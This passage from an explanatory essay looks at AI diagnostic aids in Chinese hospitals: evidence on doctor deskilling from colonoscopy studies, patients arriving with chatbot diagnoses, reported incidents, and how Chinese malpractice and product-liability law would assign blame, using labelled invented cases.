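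Wang Xiaochuan, who runs the medical AI company Baichuan, replied that the worry was unfounded. He described software that reminds doctors of what they may have missed and checks their conclusions (Liu, 2026, *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System*). He said young doctors would learn from this feedback and fewer patients would suffer from their mistakes. "The growth of doctors cannot come at the expense of current patients," he said.

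He has a commercial interest in the answer, but that last point is serious. Residents have always learned partly by making mistakes on real patients, and a hospital that withholds a useful warning for the sake of training would have to justify that to the patient. But a doctor who never learns to recognise bad advice could harm patients for the next thirty years.

Zhang and Wang Xiaochuan are also describing different designs. Zhang objects to an answer that is already in the record when the resident starts thinking, while Wang wants a check on the resident's conclusion. A record system could hold back its advice until the resident had entered a diagnosis, which would address part of Zhang's objection. Everett's trial found no clear benefit from having doctors decide first, but it measured only their scores on the day, not what they had learned.

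One doctor in Pinggu read the program's collection of similar cases when he had no patients, much as he might have read a textbook. Another, with 30 years' experience, thought that new doctors could follow the program's suggestions to reach a diagnosis and learn along the way. They may learn this way, but a resident who copies a diagnosis of tuberculosis from the program hasn't necessarily learned which findings pointed to it.

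### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

To test for deskilling, researchers have to measure how doctors perform without the software once they are used to it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, did this at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

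The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm and observed no significant loss of skill.

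| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Polish row, doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. Software that helps people find growths shouldn't have that effect, so something else probably changed as well, possibly the workload. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but had no data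 on how long the doctors spent looking.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop that could be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nobody's skill has changed. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and doctors found practically the same number per examination before and after.

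None of this rules out deskilling. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for a box to appear and paid less attention on days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may exist but disappear once doctors stop using the software altogether. If so, doctors would keep their skills in the long run, but they might still perform worse when a hospital's system fails for an afternoon.

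The Norwegian result is weaker for beginners than for experienced doctors. The beginners had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and third phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven beginners performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. After adjustment, the group's odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 21% lower to 34% higher than before AI.

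*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with and without AI, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the result.

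Zhang's argument is about learning diagnostic reasoning, which none of these studies measured. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that a doctor practises many times a day, whereas a resident on a Chinese ward has to learn which questions to ask, which findings to doubt and when a common diagnosis doesn't fit. Experienced doctors who become a little less attentive can probably recover, but a resident who has never worked through a case alone may not realise that they lack these skills.

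Chinese teaching hospitals could test this during residency by randomly assigning some wards to show the software's diagnosis at once and others to show it only after the resident has entered their own. A year later, they could examine both groups of residents without the software. The examination should include cases where the software had been wrong, because recognising those is the skill Zhang wants to protect.

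### Patients who arrive with an AI opinion

Patients can use the same kind of model before they see a doctor. Zhang told City News Service that self-diagnosis with AI can provide some clues but may lead people to think it can replace doctors (*Doctor Expounds on Principle of AI-Enabled Diagnosis and Risks*, 2026).

A chatbot has time that a busy clinic lacks. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* describes a 57-year-old woman with recurrent pain in the upper abdomen. She had consulted several surgeons and had many tests of her heart and digestive system, without a clear result. After more than 100 rounds of conversation, DeepSeek suggested somatic symptom disorder, in which distress about physical symptoms is a large part of the illness. This suggestion led to a referral to psychiatry.

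The suggestion of a psychiatric cause was reasonable after so many inconclusive tests, but a single published success is weak evidence. The same kind of pain can come from a pancreatic tumour that is hard to see on an ordinary scan, and a persuasive psychiatric explanation could delay that diagnosis.

Suppose Mrs Lin, the invented patient with the cough, asked a chatbot about it the night before her appointment and now believes she has lung cancer. Her doctor has about six minutes. Explaining why pneumonia is more likely could take three of them, and ordering another scan might be quicker. A doctor who ordered the scan for that reason would be deferring to software the hospital never chose, based on a conversation the doctor hasn't seen.

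The chatbot's opinion could also help her. If it had asked about her medicines and she had mentioned warfarin, she might herself have raised the risk of bleeding. But the quality of its answer depends on what she told it, and Energy Daily cites research suggesting that chatbots do worse in messy real conversations than in exam conditions.

Doctors can easily give too much weight to agreement between a patient's chatbot and the hospital's AI panel. Both may run on a version of DeepSeek, so they could make the same mistake. A doctor who hears a diagnosis from the patient and then reads it on the screen may feel that two independent sources have confirmed it.

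Hospitals are also starting to show patients the software's conclusions directly. At the West China Hospital of Stomatology, an AI system draws charts of the diagnosis, and a dentist there says these help patients understand their condition, according to China Daily's *China speeds up use of AI in healthcare* (2026). But if the diagnosis is wrong, the dentist has to contradict a clear chart that the patient has already seen, which is harder than ignoring a suggestion only the dentist can see.

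Researchers could fairly easily measure how much these opinions influence doctors. Some hospitals already ask patients about their symptoms on a phone before the visit, and could also ask whether they have consulted an AI and what advice they got. Researchers could then compare the tests and drugs that doctors ordered for similar patients with and without an AI opinion. They would also need to ask how worried patients were before consulting the AI, to separate the chatbot's influence from that of the patient's own worry.

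## Reported errors and who is liable for them

There is no known judgment, penalty or case report in which a doctor at a Chinese public hospital followed wrong AI advice and this was shown to have harmed the patient. Doctors who fear blame for the software's mistakes therefore have no Chinese court case to guide them.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, searched China's public database of court judgments for "medical AI" and found no dispute over harm from AI medical software. By their count, more than 830 hospitals had installed DeepSeek by June 2025. Six searches of Chinese web pages and news reports in late 2026 also found no verdict or penalty. Those searches didn't cover the court database, medical journals or English-language sources, so a published case report may exist.

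### Cases in the news

The best-known case, a lawsuit over an AI misdiagnosis, never took place. According to a story that spread online, a court in Beijing's Haidian district heard China's first such lawsuit on 13 March 2025, and the family wanted 3 million yuan. Wang and Zhou report that the story is false but use it as a hypothetical case, in which the court finds that the hospital relied on AI reports in 80% of initial cases and that doctors reviewed each for less than two minutes.

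The real reports contain much less detail. In October 2026, a family took an elderly relative to the Affiliated Hospital of Xuzhou Medical University to change a blood-pressure drug and saw the doctor consult Doubao, a consumer chatbot, on a phone. They were too uneasy to collect the new drug. According to 聯合新聞網's *江蘇醫生查「豆包AI」開降血壓藥* (2026), they raised the dose of the old one themselves, which may have been riskier. The report doesn't include Doubao's answer. Some commenters quoted in am730's *江蘇醫生開藥問AI軟件「豆包」* (2026) thought looking up a drug this way was normal, since the doctor could judge the answer and remained responsible for the prescription.

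In a reported case closer to pure deference, a man in Xi'an complained that a specialist had typed his relative's symptoms into a phone, apparently hidden under the desk, and read the AI's answer aloud as the diagnosis (聯合新聞網's *看診靠AI？* (2026)). His account is the only evidence, and the article mentions no wrong diagnosis or injury.

The reports of actual harm are about patients who trusted AI instead of a doctor. 上观新闻's *“AI说是哮喘，开雾化药就行”* (2026) describes a mother who refused a chest X-ray for her three-year-old son because of an AI diagnosis of asthma. Two days later he had severe pneumonia. The X-ray would probably have led to earlier treatment, but pneumonia can worsen in two days even with treatment.

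*患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？* (Lü, Lin and Chen, 2026) describes a man in his thirties in Henan who asked an AI about tiredness, poor appetite and dark urine, then bought drugs based on its answer. When he reached hospital, his liver enzymes were more than ten times the normal limit. His doctor said the drugs could damage the liver. But his original symptoms are typical of hepatitis, so his liver may have been inflamed before he took anything. The AI's advice could have caused the injury, worsened it or only delayed treatment.

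### How an error would come to light

Suppose Mrs Lin, the invented patient with the cough, takes levofloxacin with her warfarin and bleeds. To report this as an AI error, someone would have to connect the bleeding to the antibiotic, the antibiotic to the doctor's decision, and the decision to the software.

Manufacturers and hospitals have to report suspected adverse events involving registered medical devices to the drug regulator's monitoring system. This works best when a device visibly fails. The nodule software that did not flag Mrs Lin's lymph node worked as registered, so the radiologist might see nothing to report. A language model that the hospital set up itself may not be registered at all, in which case it isn't obvious that its mistakes belong in a device report.

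Hospitals also review deaths and other bad outcomes, but both their reviewers and government inspectors start from the signed record. This year's national inspection plan, 福建省卫生健康委's *2026年国家医疗随机监督抽查计划*, requires inspectors to check whether the tests, drugs and treatment in selected records were reasonable. As with online consultations, the record may not show whether software suggested the treatment.

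Penalty notices show that some faults, such as a missing signature, are easy to prove. The health commission of Yinchuan, a city in north-west China, fined a doctor 10,000 yuan because a diagnosis added to a record in February 2023 had no electronic signature (银川市卫生健康委, 2026). The penalty came more than three years later, after a patient complained. Checking for a signature would not have caught a doctor who copied a diagnosis from an AI model and signed it.

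A penalty notice for misusing AI might not mention AI either. *卫生健康行政处罚裁量基准（2023 版）* (2023), a guide to setting health penalties, has headings for signing a diagnosis without personally examining the patient and for breaking professional rules with serious consequences. Officials could penalise a doctor who relied blindly on a chatbot under either heading. If the notice named only the offence, a search for "AI" would miss it.

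Malpractice claims take a long time to resolve, even when the failure is conspicuous. In August 2025, in a case that didn't involve AI, a Shenzhen ambulance crew took a woman with severe abdominal pain to its own private hospital instead of the one the dispatcher had named, and she died that day. Eight months later, in April 2026, the court's experts still hadn't finished their appraisal, according to HK01's *救護車違反指令致患者失救死* (2026). Hospitals began installing DeepSeek in February 2025, so probably few lawsuits over it have reached judgment.

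The woman's family also knew that the ambulance had gone to the wrong hospital, but Mrs Lin would not know that a panel had influenced her doctor. Even if she sued, the case might be settled, or the court might not publish its judgment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrong AI advice harms 1,000 patients. If one in ten suspects a medical error, and one in ten of those sues, there are ten lawsuits. If half end in a published judgment, and one judgment in five mentions the software, a researcher searching the published judgments would find one case. The real numbers could be much higher or lower, and finding no cases could also mean that few doctors use the software.

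The error becomes nearly impossible to trace if the hospital doesn't keep the model's advice. Running the model again may not reproduce the advice, because the model's answers vary and the hospital may have updated it. The hospital would need to save the model's version, the text it received and its answer. The Xuzhou doctor used a phone, so the hospital's own system may have no record of the conversation.

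Lawsuits can bring out evidence that patients couldn't obtain alone. In the United States, two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery are suing over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. The owner of the company that added AI to the system says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries, and no court has established the cause. In September 2026, a Texas appeal court rejected the company's attempt to avoid disclosing redacted documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* (2026). Such documents might show how a company tested its product and what it knew about the risks.

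### What the law says about fault

A patient harmed by treatment in a Chinese hospital normally claims against the hospital. Under Article 1218 of the Civil Code, the hospital is liable if it or its staff were at fault. Article 1221 measures fault against the standard of medicine at the time of treatment. The Supreme People's Court also tells judges to consider the urgency of the case, differences between patients, the local level of care, and the qualifications of the hospital and its staff.

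Under what Wang and Zhou call the "reasonable doctor" standard, a court would ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the same situation. Less might be expected of a doctor in a township clinic than of one in a large Shanghai hospital. Following the software is not in itself an excuse. A doctor who doesn't re-examine a suspicious nodule because the software's result seemed certain may be at fault. Wang and Zhou also argue that a doctor who fails to review AI advice properly may breach Article 24 of the law on doctors, which requires doctors to examine patients personally.

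A hospital can itself be at fault, for example by failing to train staff or update the system. After paying the patient, a hospital can recover money from a doctor who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Wang and Zhou's example of gross negligence is accepting a suggestion that clearly contradicts medical knowledge. An ordinary mistake made under time pressure would probably not qualify, so the doctor may be more at risk of discipline by the hospital than of having to pay damages.

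You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, described the same order of liability to Lü and colleagues, in which the hospital is liable to the patient first and can then seek compensation from its staff, or from the supplier if a software defect contributed. He said that China has no specific rules on liability for AI in diagnosis and treatment, and that courts would look at whether the hospital had kept complete records. Under the Civil Code, a hospital is presumed to be at fault if it conceals or destroys the relevant medical records. It is unclear whether this presumption would apply to a panel of AI suggestions that the hospital never saved.

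### When the maker is liable

Product liability doesn't depend on fault. A patient injured by a defective medical product can claim from its maker or from the hospital, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

It is hard to say when medical software is defective, because a program with 95% sensitivity will miss one sick patient in 20 while working exactly as intended. Wang and Zhou propose asking whether the software performed as well as a "rational algorithm" should, but admit that courts would have few suitable comparisons. They therefore turn to the developer's conduct, such as how it chose training data, warned hospitals and monitored the software after sale. This would give judges something concrete to examine, but it brings back much of the question of fault that product liability was supposed to remove. Patients would also have difficulty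 finding out how a company chose its data.

They expect hospitals and doctors, rather than the developer, to pay for most misdiagnoses involving DeepSeek, because it mainly provides information and the doctor makes the diagnosis. They think a product with DeepSeek built into it should count as a medical device if it processes medical data and doctors mainly rely on its recommendations. Heavy reliance would therefore strengthen the case against the product's maker, but it would also be evidence that the doctors hadn't used their own judgement.

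Liu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, also regard medical AI as a product that assists doctors, but they would make claims against its makers easier by lowering the patient's burden of proof and counting more companies as producers. Their proposal matters when a hospital combines one company's model with another's software and its own collection of guidelines, since each party could blame the others.

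### The duty to tell the patient

Hospitals can also be liable for failing to inform patients, which Wang and Zhou call medical ethics liability. In one court case they discuss, a hospital used a surgical robot to locate a problem in a patient's brain and guide electrodes into the skull. The hospital lost because it hadn't told the patient's guardian about the robot and its risks, so the court didn't need to find that the robot had made an error.

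The duty to get written consent covers surgery and other risky procedures. A list of possible diagnoses on a doctor's screen is much less invasive, so the judgment doesn't establish that Mrs Lin's doctor had to mention it. Wang and Zhou think doctors should tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis. This would also make errors easier to trace, because patients would know what to ask about.

### Whether the fault rules still fit

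Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨*, disagrees that the existing principles will always be enough. He accepts them as long as AI doesn't change who is really providing the care. He argues that once an autonomous system changes what caused the injury, looking for the doctor's fault would be unfair to patients and doctors. He wants the law to impose duties on AI operators and set a standard for a reasonable AI.

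Liu and the Hunan scholars might well reach the same result for a panel that suggests diagnoses, because a doctor still decides. They would find it harder to agree about a doctor who signs hundreds of drafts a week and changes hardly any, because that doctor legally made every decision but the software may have determined most of them.

Zhang Wenhong, the infectious-disease specialist who opposes building AI into record systems, wants the law to state that doctors bear full responsibility and AI only assists. He told reporters that this would stop doctors from shifting the blame (HK01's *張文宏：患者盲從AI易誤診威脅生命* (2026)). According to the article in Asharq Al-Awsat, however, supervision requires the time and authority to check a recommendation and refuse it. It is fair to hold doctors fully responsible when they have half an hour for a difficult case, but when they have six minutes for each patient,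 the rule mostly determines who is blamed.

### Two invented cases

In one version of Mrs Lin's story, her doctor follows wrong advice. The panel suggests pneumonia and recommends levofloxacin, and the doctor accepts without asking what medicines she takes. Within a week she returns with a bleeding stomach. A blood test shows that the effect of her warfarin has become far too strong, probably because of the levofloxacin.

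The hospital would probably lose, because a reasonable doctor asks about other medicines before prescribing a drug that interacts with several of them. That would probably outweigh the hospital's defense that the patient left warfarin off the waiting-room questionnaire and the prescription check gave no warning. The doctor's omission looks like ordinary negligence, so the hospital might be unable to recover its payment from the doctor. A claim against the model's maker would be weak, because the advice was reasonable for the record the model received. The patient might do better by arguing that the program should have told the doctor to ask about blood thinners.

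In the other version, the doctor rejects correct advice. This time the software flags the enlarged lymph node, and the panel ranks lung cancer first and recommends a biopsy. The doctor thinks an infection is more likely and treats that. Five months later, another hospital finds cancer.

The outcome here depends on the doctor's reasons. Wang and Zhou argue that a doctor isn't negligent if a considerable number of respected colleagues would support the choice, even if it later proves wrong. Many might support treating the infection and repeating the scan within weeks, especially if the doctor had written down why, but few would support doing nothing more about the lymph node. If the doctor was at fault, the experts would still have to estimate how much difference the five months made, and the hospital might pay for only part of the harm. Mrs Lin would have no product liability claim, since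 the software was right.

### Which decision is easier to defend

On the law alone, a doctor who carefully rejected correct AI advice is easier to defend than one who carelessly accepted wrong advice, provided that the record shows a good reason for the rejection and a plan for follow-up. Zhang Xiaomei (2026) supports this reading in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*. She argues that an AI's output isn't itself the medical standard of the time, so rejecting it doesn't prove fault. In her view, courts should ask whether the doctor used the software prudently and checked its result.

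However, Zhang Xiaomei expects the standard to change as the technology develops. Wang and Zhou think a doctor may be at fault for sticking to a traditional treatment purely for safety and ignoring a newer one suggested by the software. In a few years, a neurologist might find it hard to justify routinely dismissing software that had reduced strokes in a large trial.

The evidence may also look worse for the doctor who disagreed. If the hospital saved the panel, Mrs Lin's lawyer can show the court a dated warning of lung cancer, whereas a doctor who agreed with the software has no contrary warning to explain. The judge won't see the other warnings that turned out to be false.

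American research suggests that disagreeing with AI affects how people assign blame to doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a finding that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), a radiologist may seem more liable after rejecting an AI that correctly found a bleed or a cancer, while jurors may be more forgiving when the AI was wrong.

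The way doctors use the software can reduce their risk of liability. In a mock-jury study, participants judged a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read than when the radiologist had done a single read (AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026)). The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for the extra care.

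Chinese courts rely heavily on expert appraisers, who should know that software raises false alarms but may still be swayed by hindsight. Wang and Zhou worry that answers patients get from DeepSeek could mislead appraisers about whether a treatment was reasonable. A warning from the hospital's own system would presumably influence them more.

The legal pressure to defer therefore depends on what the hospital records. If it keeps the AI's advice but not the doctor's reasons, doctors are safer agreeing with the advice. If it keeps both, a careful doctor has a defence. If it keeps neither, the law gives doctors little incentive to follow or override the advice, because nobody can later tell which they did. A hospital's lawyers might prefer to keep neither, since a record of the advice can help the patient as easily as the hospital.

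A doctor who is short of time can also avoid the choice by ordering whatever test the software suggests. This is easy to defend if the patient turns out to be ill, and the patient and the insurer pay for it. The pressure to defer is therefore probably strongest when the software recommends doing more. If it advised against a scan, the doctor would still have to explain a missed cancer, and might well order the scan anyway.
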